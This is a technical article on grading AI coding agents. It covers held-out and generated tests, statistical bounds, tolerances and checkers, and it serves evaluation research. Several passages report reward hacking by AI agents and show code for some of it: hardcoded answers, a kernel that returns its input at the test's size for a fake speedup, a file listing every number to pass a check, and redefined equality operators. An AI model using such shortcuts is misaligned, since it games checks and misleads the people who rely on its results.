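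Hidden checks may lead agents to attempt more shortcuts. When Thaman linked steps into chains, the exploit rate rose sharply at five steps, the first length that includes a step graded against criteria the agent can't access. Thaman attributes this to agents being more inclined to take shortcuts when they can't verify their own work. But longer chains also require more work, and the fifth step is a different kind of task, so the hidden check may not be the cause.

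### Why held-out tests added little in EvilGenie

Results from Gabor and colleagues look less favourable to hidden tests. They gave three coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and compared ways of detecting reward hacking. One method checked whether a program passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Another showed the problem and the program to a language model judge. They found the judge highly effective and saw only minimal improvement from the hidden tests.

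The tests agreed with the problem statement on 145 of the problems. The other nine problems were ambiguous, and their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the statement. In one, any pair of numbers with a certain property was a valid answer, but the tests accepted only (20250126, 1) for the input 1. An agent could hardly pass such a test without hardcoding the answer.

The table covers the faulty programs that passed all the visible tests, according to the final classification. Here, a heuristic is a program that works for many or all of the test cases without solving the general problem.

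| Program | Failed a held-out test | Passed all held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers, clear problems | 2 | 0 |
| Heuristics, clear problems | 3 | 3 |
| Honest attempts that were too slow or missed a case | 4 | none identified |
| Hardcoded answers, ambiguous problems | 5 | 3 |

Held-out tests caught both hardcoded programs on the clear problems, as the calculation for stored answers suggests, but missed half of the heuristics. One heuristic from the same experiments, written by Claude Code, tries every possibility for small inputs and prints 0 for all larger ones. If most large inputs in the test set have the answer 0, the program will probably pass most of the held-out ones too. A judge reading the code can see the line that prints 0, regardless of which inputs the test contains.

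The comparison is also about detecting cheating, which differs slightly from grading. The four honest attempts count as false alarms in cheating detection, but a grader should fail them because three were too slow and one missed an edge case. By that standard, the held-out tests caught nine of the twelve programs on the clear problems that had passed the visible tests but were known to be faulty. GPT-5, acting as a judge, correctly classified the four attempts as honest, but an evaluator who relied on that verdict alone would have accepted four faulty programs.

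The judge's error rate is uncertain too. On the clear problems solved with Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of reward hacking, but only 12 cases were known across the clear and ambiguous problems combined. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 problems by hand, mostly ones that a judge or another automated check had flagged. They spot-checked some unflagged programs and assumed the rest were legitimate, so a hack that every method missed would not be counted as an error.

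Contest programs are also short and precisely specified, which probably makes them easier to judge. Gabor and colleagues note that in ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests are altered so that no honest solution can pass, judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench tasks than on LiveCodeBench problems. Held-out tests usually cost less than a judge, and misleading comments in the code are less likely to affect their results.

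Holding out up to ten existing cases is not really a fair test of fresh generation, because those cases share the gaps of the original set, whereas a generator can keep producing inputs outside it. Ten inputs are also likely to miss rare errors. If a program is wrong on 1% of generated inputs, ten draws expose it only about 10% of the time, while a thousand almost always expose it.

However, fresh generation would not necessarily have caught the three missed heuristics. A generator that mostly produces large inputs with the answer 0 has the same weakness as the contest tests. It could do worse, because people who write contest tests often include difficult cases on purpose. At least some of the slow programs failed because the largest test case happened to be in the held-out set, and they would have passed with a generator that had a low size limit. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that gaps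 in LiveCodeBench's tests may explain their result, and suggest having an advanced model write more comprehensive tests.

*SpecBench* tests agents on larger programs and shows how much more a different hidden test set can find. Zhao and colleagues wrote an average of 93 held-out tests per task rather than setting tests aside at random. These tests combine features that the visible tests cover one at a time. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on the search strategy.

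These held-out tests are fixed, so the gap does not come from generating inputs after the agent stops. New inputs that each tested only one feature would have missed many of the failures that caused the gap.

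## How much of the input space the generator reaches

A generated input exposes a wrong candidate only if it falls in the candidate's failure region, the set of inputs on which the candidate is wrong. If n inputs are drawn independently and each has probability p of falling in that region, the probability that all n miss it is (1 − p)^n. A candidate that is wrong on 1% of draws therefore passes a test of 100 draws 37% of the time and a test of 300 draws 5% of the time.

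### What n passes show

An evaluator doesn't know p but can bound it if the candidate agreed with the reference on all n draws. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the highest error rate at which a candidate would still pass every draw at least 5% of the time. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the solution is about 3/n. After n passes and no failures, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

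| Draws passed | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

The 95% confidence level means that a candidate wrong on at least 1% of draws has at least a 95% chance of failing a 300-draw test. It doesn't mean that a candidate that passes has a 95% chance of being wrong on less than 1% of draws. If an agent submits 1,000 candidates, each wrong on 2% of draws, about two will pass, and the 1% bound will be false for both.

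The bound also applies only to the generator's distribution. To bound the error rate in real use, an evaluator has to know how that distribution compares with the distribution of inputs in use. If no input is more than r times as likely in use as under the generator, the error rate in use is at most r times p. With 3,000 passed draws and r = 10, the upper bound is 0.1% for p and 1% for the error rate in use. If users supply inputs that the generator never produces, no such r exists, and the passed draws are no evidence about those inputs.

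### One wrong program under five generators

This candidate for the search task reads only the first 50 elements:

```
def first_above(a, K):
    for i in range(min(50, len(a))):
        if a[i] > K:
            return i, a[i]
    return -1, -1
```

Suppose the generator fills a list with 1,000 random values and sets K to the median of their distribution. Each element has an even chance of exceeding K. The candidate gives a wrong answer only if none of the first 50 elements exceeds K, which has probability 2^−50, or about one in 10^15. A grader that tested a million lists per second would need about 36 years on average to find the error.

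The generator could instead fill the list with values below K and put a single larger value at a uniformly random position. The candidate misses that value whenever it lies among the last 950 elements, so it errs on 95% of draws. Other ways of choosing K fall in between:

| How the generator sets up the search | Candidate errs on | Chance that 100 draws miss the error |
|---|---|---|
| K at the median | 2^−50 of draws | almost 100% |
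| K at the 90th percentile | 0.5% | 60% |
| K random, from the same uniform distribution as the elements | 1.9% | 15% |
| K at the 99th percentile | 60% | practically 0 |
| One match, at a random position | 95% | practically 0 |

After 300 passes with K at the median, an evaluator can correctly conclude that the candidate errs on less than 1% of such draws. But if someone used the candidate to find the first reading above an alarm level in a long list of sensor readings that are nearly all below it, the candidate would miss most of the alarms.

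The generator needs to produce both lists with one planted match and ordinary random lists. A program that returns the last match instead of the first is correct on every list with a single match, but ordinary random lists expose the error almost immediately.

### A kernel that returned its input unchanged

KernelBench, the set of GPU programming tasks discussed earlier, draws its inputs at random, but from a narrow distribution. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the 250 problems, with five attempts per problem, and found programs that were correct only because the input numbers all lay between 0 and 1.

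One problem asks for a faster ReLU, an operation in neural networks that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a program that works like this:

```
def relu(x):
    if x.shape == (4096, 393216):    # the size used in the test
        return x
    return real_relu(x)
```

ReLU leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, so returning the input was correct on every test. The program did no work and recorded a speedup of 374. It is wrong on any array of that size that contains a negative number, but the generator never produced negative numbers, so p was exactly zero and no number of draws would have exposed the error.

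Zhang and colleagues added a hidden suite that checks each program on four versions of the standard inputs:

| Change to the inputs | Errors it is meant to expose |
|---|---|
| None | ordinary mistakes |
| Multiplied by 3 | overflow, and rounding errors that grow with the size of the numbers |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | underflow, and division by very small numbers |
| Multiplied by −1 | shortcuts that need positive numbers |

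A program has to pass on all four. Negation caught the most programs for every model, including the ReLU shortcut.

Some of the programs that failed were honest attempts with a numerical weakness. In one task that rescales data, GPT-5.5 computed the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For the numbers 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002, the two terms are about 100,020,001.67 and 100,020,001. Single-precision numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the subtraction loses the difference of 0.67. The program's error stayed below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

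The hidden suite changed at least one verdict on 14% of the problems. On 11.6%, it was the only one of the study's two corrections to change a verdict, and on the other 2.4% both did. A problem counts if any of the seven models had a program that passed the standard check and failed the hidden one, so 14% is not the share of programs that were wrong. Of the 29 problems in the 11.6%, 26 require a single operation, where shortcuts are easiest.

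The other correction was to the timing. KernelBench compares each program's speed with that of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, but it had run PyTorch without a setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on recent graphics processors. A program could look fast just by using that faster mode. With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its programs were slower than PyTorch on average.

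Most of that fall came from timing against the new baseline. On chains of operations, the new baseline cut the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then cut it to 0.85. On single operations, the hidden tests cut it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then cut it to 0.90. On a logarithmic scale, the hidden tests account for about 5% of the fall on chains and 38% on single operations. On whole networks, the third kind of problem, the hidden tests affected only 2 of 50. Weighting the three kinds by their number of problems suggests that the hidden tests caused roughly a sixth of the overall fall.

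### Why four fixed transformations are not enough

The four versions are the same for every program, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate them. They also leave a gap on the ReLU problem. The standard inputs are all positive and the negated ones all negative, so no test array mixes the two. This program would almost always pass all four versions:

```
def relu(x):
    if x[0, 0] > 0:
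        return x
    return zeros_like(x)
```

A single array drawn from a normal distribution centered at zero would expose the flaw. New random values help only if the generator can also produce new patterns.

The suite also keeps the array sizes fixed. Zhang and colleagues defend this choice with the example of a program written by GPT-5.5, whose loop always runs over 64 channels, the number in the test. Because that number is fixed at compile time, the compiler can unroll the loop and keep intermediate values in fast memory, and the program ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Programmers who write GPU code by hand also write it for fixed sizes, so a test with 128 channels would fail the program for an ordinary optimization.

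Varying the sizes would not have caught the ReLU shortcut either, unless some arrays kept the original size, because the program computes a real ReLU at all other sizes. But fixed sizes also hide real mistakes, such as the broken code for leftover elements described earlier. The task statement should determine whether the generator varies the sizes. If it specifies 64 channels, other numbers are invalid inputs. If it allows any number, the generator should vary it but still use the advertised size for some draws.

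After both corrections, 453 programs still passed and beat PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read them all. Both models flagged six, and a manual review found that four were wrong and two were legitimately specialized to the test's sizes. The true number of wrong programs may be higher, because one of the models flagged another eight, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications whose outputs stayed within the allowed error.

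One confirmed case shows how a summary can hide an error. The task was to multiply each column of a large matrix by its own target, either 1 or −1, subtract the results from 1, replace negative values with zero and average everything. The program applied the targets to the rows instead. With more than a billion independent random entries, the two averages are almost equal. In a small matrix whose columns differ, they are not:

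| | Column 1 (target 1) | Column 2 (target −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Row 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The correct average is 0.6, but the program's method gives 1.0. None of the four transformations makes the columns differ systematically, so the hidden suite could not detect this error.

Another of the four programs computed running products and stopped as soon as the product reached exactly zero. This is correct for finite numbers, because the product then stays zero, and goes wrong only if an infinity or a "not a number" value comes later. Whether the program should fail depends on whether the task allows such values.

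### Building a generator

The evaluator therefore has to write down which inputs are valid before generating any. For the search task, that means deciding whether the list may be empty and whether K may be infinite. A separate program, the validator, can then check every generated input against these rules. If the validator accepts invalid inputs, correct candidates may crash on them and fail. If it is too strict, it removes unusual but valid inputs that expose errors.

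*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to build validators for programming contest problems. For each problem, the model wrote 10 valid inputs and 30 that broke a rule only slightly. It also wrote three validators, and the system kept the one that classified the most inputs correctly. The slightly invalid inputs are useful for comparing validators because even a poor validator rejects obviously invalid ones.

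Random inputs can miss boundary cases. Suppose a candidate for the search task wrongly accepts elements equal to K. If the generator draws real numbers, a tie almost never occurs, and the candidate passes. If it draws ten whole numbers and K from 0 to 99, the candidate errs on about 2.9% of inputs. A better way to find such errors is to test every small input. If all values are 0, 1 or 2, there are only 120 combinations of K and a list of up to three elements. One of them, the list [1] with K = 1, always exposes the error.

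The generator needs large inputs as well as small ones, both to expose a program that reads only 50 elements and to catch programs that are too slow. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) describes 16 generated tests for a contest problem that allowed sizes up to 100,000. None of the tests had a size above 5, so slow programs passed. The language model that wrote the tests also had to supply the expected outputs, so it kept to cases it could work out. An evaluator with a reference program can run it to get the expected outputs for large inputs.

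For the search task, a reasonable generator might combine these parts:

| Part of the generator | A wrong program it exposes |
|---|---|
| All 120 small inputs | one that accepts elements equal to K |
| Random lists with many matches | one that returns the last match |
| Long lists with one match at a random position | one that reads only the first 50 elements |
| Lengths just above and below multiples of eight | one that mishandles leftover elements |
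| Values of both signs | one that assumes positive numbers |
| Very long lists with no match | one that is too slow |

The generator must be able to plant the match anywhere in the list, because Budanaz and colleagues found programs that exploited a generator that planted it in only one part.

Splitting the draws among several kinds of input weakens the bound for each kind. After 300 passes spread evenly over ten kinds, the bound on p is 1% for the mixture but about 10% for each kind, because each got only 30 draws. Taking the kinds in turn is better than choosing among them at random. Suppose that, on average, a tenth of 100 draws are lists with one planted match, and only these expose the program that reads 50 elements. If the generator picks the kind at random for each draw, the program passes about once in 20,000 runs. If it always makes exactly ten such lists, the program passes about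 once in 10 trillion runs, because no run can end up with only two or three of them.

### Why coverage can mislead

Programmers often judge tests by code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Low coverage is a useful warning. In the ReLU case, a coverage report on the candidate would have shown that the real computation never ran during KernelBench's test. An evaluator can produce such a report after grading and write new inputs for any part that never ran.

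High coverage is much weaker evidence. Running the program that reads only 50 elements on two one-element lists, one with a match and one without, executes every line and branch. Coverage misses the bug because it measures only existing code, and the code to search the rest of the list is missing.

### Testing the generator on wrong programs

A more direct audit runs the generated tests on programs known to be right or wrong and counts how many they classify correctly. *CodeContests+* (2025) did this for 10,166 contest problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each, 1.72 million in all. Tests that reject correct programs are probably faulty, and tests that accept incorrect ones cover too little. An evaluator without a collection of submissions can create wrong programs by making small changes to the reference, such as replacing > with ≥.

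EvalPlus showed the need for stronger tests in 2023. It makes new inputs by altering existing ones and runs a correct program to get the outputs. HumanEval, one of the benchmarks it extended, had an average of 7.7 tests per problem. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that pass rates fell by 15% with 80 times as many tests.

But adding more tests of the same kind soon stops helping. Ma and colleagues generated random inputs for 1,840 contest problems, with about 37 wrong submissions per problem. As they added inputs, the share of wrong programs they caught levelled off below 100%. They attribute this to correlation between tests, since a new input often catches the same programs as an earlier one.

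The curve can level off even though (1 − p)^n approaches zero for any p above zero, because the formula describes one program and the curve averages over many. If half the wrong programs have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0, 100 draws catch nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so the curve levels off at 50%. *AetherCode* (2025) also warns that large amounts of random data leave special cases uncovered. Its standard for a finished test set is that every collected correct program passes and every collected wrong one fails.

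Ma and colleagues' best method used both correct and incorrect human solutions to design its inputs. It caught 90.6% of wrong programs, but caught every known wrong program on only 32.6% of problems. If the misses were spread evenly, the second figure would be about 3%, so the misses must be concentrated on certain problems. A generator can have a good average and still be useless for a particular task, so an evaluator should audit each task separately.

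Invalid inputs can also distort an audit. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested four published test sets for contest problems after removing the invalid inputs. Its figures cover 1,000 problems where the judge only compares outputs. Zhou and colleagues tested the same four sets, but their figures include the effect of invalid inputs. The HARDTESTGEN method produced one of the sets, HardTests, while CodeContests and TACO are older collections.

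| Test set | Valid inputs | Wrong programs accepted, invalid inputs removed | Wrong programs accepted, invalid inputs kept | Correct programs rejected, invalid inputs removed | Correct programs rejected, invalid inputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.4% | 23.7% | 7.7% | 1.0% | 46.3% |
| TACO | 81.8% | 16.3% | 11.5% | 3.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 97.3% | 20.8% | 12.1% | 1.7% | 25.8% |
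| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 4.0% | 31.6% |

CodeContests appears to be the best of the four at catching wrong programs when its invalid inputs are included, but it is the worst when they are removed. Many wrong programs probably failed only because an invalid input made them crash, and invalid inputs crashed correct programs too. They can't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because CodeContests+ has hardly any invalid inputs and its figures differ too. The studies used different samples of problems and programs, and may have compared outputs differently. Still, evaluators who report the share of wrong programs caught should always report the share of correct programs rejected as well.

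Zhou and colleagues' own tests did better on both counts, accepting 3.7% of wrong programs and rejecting 14.1% of correct ones. On a separate set of 720 recent problems, with submissions written by language models, both rates were just over 1%. They then removed parts of the generator one at a time:

| Generator | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.3% |
| Without exhaustive small inputs | 1.7% |
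| Without random and extreme inputs | 1.6% |
| Without inputs designed to be slow | 1.4% |

Each figure has a margin of 0.2 points, so the experiment is only weak evidence for any single part. The parts probably overlap, since a wrong program often fails on several kinds of input.

The wrong programs used to audit a generator should resemble those it will be used to catch. Ma and colleagues found that language models' mistakes cluster together more than human mistakes do. When they took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, the site found errors in 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found on three programming benchmarks that tests accept wrong programs more often when the programs come from a more capable model. An audit based on the mistakes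 of older, less capable models could therefore make a generator look better than it is.

### Inputs aimed at one candidate

An evaluator can also read the candidate and look for an input that breaks it. Shi and colleagues built an agent that does this by studying the candidate, running small experiments on it and writing code that generates an input meant to make it fail. A validator checks the input, and a correct program supplies the expected output, so the agent doesn't have to produce the right answer itself.

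With DeepSeek V3.2, the agent broke 65% of the wrong programs it targeted, all of which had passed weaker tests, but only 24% with the model's reasoning turned off. Adding the new inputs to CodeContests+ cut the share of wrong programs accepted from 14.3% to 3.7%. That improvement may be partly circular, since the agent wrote the inputs to break particular wrong programs from the same collection, and a new candidate could have a different error.

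Some errors are almost impossible to find without reading the program. About 0.4% of the submissions compared texts by a short numerical fingerprint with fixed parameters, so they treated different texts as equal when the fingerprints matched. Random texts rarely have the same fingerprint, but anyone who has read the program can calculate a pair that does. The agent made every one of these submissions fail.

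The rule of three doesn't apply to inputs chosen by targeted search, because they aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution. They also make the test harder for some candidates than for others. An evaluator who wants to compare agents could score them all on the same random draws and report the results of the targeted search separately.

### When a candidate gets many tries

All these calculations assume one submission. A wrong candidate that passes a fresh test 5% of the time has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of passing at least once in 20 tries.

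As with stored answers, the remedy is to test more inputs per submission, which takes little extra compute. If a candidate is wrong on 1% of generated inputs, going from 300 inputs to 600 cuts its chance of passing a single test from 5% to 0.24%. Its chance of passing at least once in 20 tries is then about 5%, the same as for one try with 300 inputs.

How far a pass can be trusted also depends on how often the agent gets the task right. Iyengar gives an exact formula. Let c be the probability that an attempt is correct and f the probability that a wrong attempt passes. If correct attempts always pass and the attempts are independent, the share of passing attempts that are correct is c / (c + f(1 − c)). This share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so making more attempts raises the chance of getting a pass but doesn't make a pass more trustworthy.

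With f = 5%, and an agent that stops at its first pass or after 20 attempts, the results are:

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Ends with a correct pass | Ends with a wrong pass | Never passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| 1% | 12% | 59% | 29% |
| 0 | 0 | 64% | 36% |

On hard tasks, most of the programs that pass are wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern with human-written unit tests. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder tasks that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. When each wrong program accepted carried a penalty, further attempts soon did more harm than good. The table is only a rough guide because it assumes independent attempts, whereas an agent usually revises an earlier draft.

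The evaluator can also create extra attempts by rerunning the grader after a crash or a timeout. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a system that repeats a check until it passes, without recording the attempts, fills its accepted set with programs that passed by luck. With fresh inputs, each new seed gives a wrong candidate another chance to pass, even if the grader works perfectly. After a grader crash, the evaluator should therefore repeat the run with the same seed and record both runs.

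## Deciding whether two outputs agree: rounding, several right answers and flaky runs

The simplest way to compare the candidate's output with the reference's is exact equality. It suits the search task, where the answer is a position and a value copied from the list. Budanaz and colleagues require it for all outputs of whole numbers or true/false values. For many other tasks, exact equality rejects correct programs, and every way of loosening it lets some wrong programs pass.

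### Where exact comparison rejects correct work

Single-precision numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so they can't represent every whole number above 16,777,216. The sum of 16,777,216, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order of addition:

| Order | First step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 16,777,216 + 1, which rounds to 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| Small numbers first | 1 + 1 = 2 | 16,777,218 |

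If the reference adds numbers from left to right, exact comparison can fail a correct program that adds them in a different order, because the order affects rounding. Fast programs often change the order because they split the list among several processors and then add up the partial sums.

Rounding can change whole-number outputs too, such as a code for which of two lists has the larger sum. Suppose the lists are [16777216, 1, 1] and [16777216, 0, 0]. In 32-bit floating point, adding from left to right gives a tie, while adding the small numbers first makes the first list's sum larger. The comparator should accept either answer when the sums are so close that rounding could change the result.

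When the order of the output doesn't matter, as in a list of all customers who bought something in May, the grader can sort both outputs before comparing them. Converting them to sets is wrong if repeated entries matter, because [2, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 3] both become {2, 3}.

Ties also allow more than one right answer. For example, the largest element of [7, 3, 7] is at positions 0 and 2. The evaluator can state a rule in the task, such as "return the first", or accept any position that holds the largest value. Removing ties from the generated inputs is worse, because ties expose real errors, such as accepting elements equal to K in the search task.

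### Checking an answer against the task

Some tasks have several very different right answers. Suppose a program has to choose the most valuable set of packages that weighs at most 7 kilograms in total. Package A weighs 3 kilograms and is worth 50 euros, B weighs 4 and is worth 40, and C weighs 7 and is worth 90. The highest possible value is 90 euros, from either C alone or A and B together. If the reference returns C, exact comparison fails every program that returns A and B.

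A checker tests the output against the task instead. It uses the reference only to find out how good an answer has to be:

```
def agree(x, chosen, ref_chosen):
    if any(i < 0 or i >= len(x.weights) for i in chosen):
        return False                 # no such package
    if len(set(chosen)) < len(chosen):
        return False                 # the same package twice
    if sum(x.weights[i] for i in chosen) > x.limit:
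        return False                 # too heavy
    return value(x, chosen) >= value(x, ref_chosen)
```

| Output | Weight | Value | Exact comparison with C | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 7 | 90 | pass | pass |
| A, B | 7 | 90 | fail | pass |
| A | 3 | 50 | fail | fail, worth too little |
| B, C | 11 | 130 | fail | fail, too heavy |
| A, A | 6 | 100 | fail | fail, same package twice |

An incorrect program can easily pass if the checker omits a test. Without the test for repeated packages, loading A twice would beat the reference. The checker also has to test for valid positions, because in Python the position −3 also refers to the first of three packages, so the output [0, −3] loads A twice without repeating a number. It has to calculate the total value itself, because a candidate could report a false one.

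If a valid answer is worth more than the reference's, the reference missed the best answer. The candidate should pass, and the evaluator should look into the reference.

Some checkers need no reference. To check a sorted list, for example, the grader can test that the elements are in order and that they are the same elements as in the input. It needs both tests, because a list of zeros would pass the first one whatever the input was.

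Evaluators who try a grader only on the reference solution can easily miss that it rejects other valid solutions. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) graded solutions without internet access, using a store of software libraries that contained only what the reference solution needed. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 other accepted solutions failed. All six passed once the libraries they used were added to the store. The researchers chose tasks where this problem was likely, so 6 in 15 is not a general rate.

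Tests can also require details that the task never mentions, as in the EvilGenie problem described earlier, whose tests accepted only one of many valid pairs. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used automated judges to flag SWE-bench-style tasks whose tests would fail some reasonable correct fix. On the flagged tasks, 90% of 2,434 failing patches failed only the tests for the requested change, compared with 51% of 812 on tasks that no judge flagged. This suggests that the flagged tasks' tests rejected some correct patches, but a patch that fails only those tests can still be wrong. The study therefore also relaxed the tests and regraded existing patches without rerunning any agent. An evaluator who has kept the frozen files can do the same whenever a comparator turns out to be too strict.

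Comparators can be too loose as well. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, present SplitBench, a framework that keeps the expected answers outside the environment where the candidate runs. They used an AI agent to attack tasks from existing benchmarks. One task was to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in the file, so one attempt passed by writing every number below ten million.

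The comparator should also receive only plain data. In Python, a program can return an object whose equality test always returns true, so the object equals any expected answer. Houlamy and colleagues note that agents have passed tests by redefining comparison operators. SplitBench accepts only a single value in JSON, a standard text format for data that can't contain code.

### A tolerance for rounding

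For floating-point numbers, comparators usually accept small differences. Budanaz and colleagues accept an output element x if

|x − x_ref| ≤ atol + rtol × |x_ref|

Here x_ref is the reference's value for the same element, rtol is a relative tolerance, and atol is an absolute tolerance that matters mainly when x_ref is close to zero. In single precision, rtol is 0.001 and atol is 0.00001. If the reference's value is 2, the candidate's value can be anything from 1.99799 to 2.00201.

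Long sums collect more rounding error, so the grader raises atol, if necessary, to

ε × √ℓ × max|x_ref|

where ℓ is the number of terms added to produce one output element, and max|x_ref| is the largest absolute value in the reference's output. The machine epsilon ε is the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the format can represent. In single precision, it is about 0.000000119.

The square root is there because rounding errors partly cancel. If a million additions all rounded in the same direction, the relative error could reach about a million times ε, or 12%. Independent errors go in both directions, so they typically add up to about a thousand times ε, or 0.012%.

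Suppose a program adds a million single-precision numbers between 0 and 1, and the reference's sum is 500,000:

| Part of the tolerance | Calculation | Allowed difference |
|---|---|---|
| atol, raised for the long sum | 0.000000119 × 1,000 × 500,000 | 60 |
| rtol × x_ref | 0.001 × 500,000 | 500 |
| Total | | 560 |

Most of this allowance is unrelated to the length of the sum. A program that skips the last 900 numbers is off by about 450 and passes. More inputs drawn the same way won't expose the error, but different inputs will. The generator could put much larger numbers at the end of the list, or fill the list with whole numbers from −16 to 16. In the second case, every partial sum is a whole number within 16,000,000 of zero, which single precision represents exactly, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result and the grader can require exact equality.

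The rule can instead be too strict when large terms cancel. A million numbers from a normal distribution centered at zero might add up to 3, which gives an allowed difference of about 0.0034. But the partial sums run into the hundreds, and adding in single precision produces an error of around 0.01, so a correct program can fail. Budanaz and colleagues found that on some of the original inputs, no tolerance could both accept reordered sums and reject wrong outputs. They repaired the inputs of 201 of the 494 routines they adapted from other benchmarks, presumably in part for this reason.

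If a sum is long enough, rounding alone can use up the whole relative tolerance. In single precision, this happens at about 70 million terms. The grader then reports the case as ungradeable, so it doesn't count against the candidate.

In 16-bit formats, the square-root rule becomes too loose at a much smaller number of terms. In bfloat16, common in machine learning, ε is 0.0078, so the allowance for a million terms would be 780% of the largest value. For these formats, Budanaz and colleagues assume that a program adds the numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on. Each number then passes through only about 20 additions, and the allowance is 8%. A program that adds from left to right in bfloat16 may well fail, but its result would be badly wrong anyway. In this format 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so a sum of a million ones stops at 256.

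### What the tolerance lets through

An elementwise tolerance can miss a small error that affects the whole output. If every reference value is 0.001, an output that is 1% too large everywhere differs by only 0.00001 per element and passes. Budanaz and colleagues therefore added a check on the whole output:

‖x − x_ref‖ ≤ rtol × ‖x_ref‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared elements. The inflated output is off by 1% on this measure, and the limit is 0.1%, so it fails.

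Both checks can miss errors in small values that appear next to large ones. Suppose an output has two elements, each the sum of a million terms, and the reference's values are 1,000,000 and 1. The raised atol is about 119 for both elements, so a candidate that returns 100 for the second one passes both checks. The evaluator can avoid this by generating inputs whose output values are all similar in magnitude.

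To measure how often wrong outputs pass, Budanaz and colleagues corrupted the double-precision output of every routine in 17 ways. With the tolerance from their experiments, the grader accepted at most 2.1% of the corrupted outputs for loop routines and at most 7.0% for scientific routines. The whole-output check cut the rate for scientific routines to at most 3.2%. The error in correct, optimized builds was at most 3.8% of what the whole-output check allows, so the check could be about 26 times stricter without failing any of them.

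These figures are for single outputs. A wrong program has to pass on every draw, so wrong programs should pass less often than wrong outputs do. The exception is a program whose error is small on every draw, like the one that skips 900 numbers. The study also covers only double precision. In 8-bit formats, the same grader allows relative errors of 12.5% or 25%, so wrong outputs probably pass more often.

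Zhang and colleagues measured how much a stricter tolerance changes a benchmark's results. They graded the seven models' KernelBench programs with tolerances of 0.001 and 0.0001. These are the results for the 100 problems with a single operation:

| Model | Solved at 0.001 | Solved at 0.0001 | Speedup at 0.001 | Speedup at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 73% | 0.29 | 0.57 |
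| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 80% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77% | 75% | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The choice of tolerance changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7's solve rate is 18 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8's at the looser tolerance and 4 points lower at the stricter one. On chains of operations, no model's solve rate changes by more than about 6 points between the two tolerances.

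The stricter tolerance also makes several models look faster, although their programs are the same. The programs that fail at 0.0001 mostly add up long lists, and these tend to be slower than PyTorch, so removing them raises the average speedup of the rest. A report that gave only the speedup of correct programs would make GPT-5.5 look better under the stricter test, even though it solved fewer problems.

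Zhang and colleagues argue for a relative error limit of 0.001. By the square-root rule, a sum of a million terms has a relative error of about 0.00012, and several such steps in a row can bring it to 0.0006, so a limit of 0.0001 would fail correct programs. This is a good argument against 0.0001, but it doesn't show that every program with an error between the two limits is correct. An evaluator can set the limit for each task based on the length of its sums, so that tasks without long sums get a stricter limit.

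### The same program with different results

A comparator can be well designed and still give different verdicts on the same program, because the program's output or running time changes between runs. The common sources of variation differ in whether the candidate is at fault:

| Source | What changes | Is the candidate at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Threads | which part of a parallel program finishes first | yes, if the answer depends on it and the task allows only one answer |
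| Atomic operations | the order in which GPU threads add to a shared total, and so the rounding | no, if the difference is within the tolerance |
| Hash order | the order in which a program goes through a set | only if the task specifies an order |
| Clocks | dates in the output, or decisions based on elapsed time | usually, unless the task involves time |
| Unseeded randomness | samples and random starting points | not if the task asks for random results |
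| Timeouts and machine load | whether a slow program finishes in time | often hard to tell |

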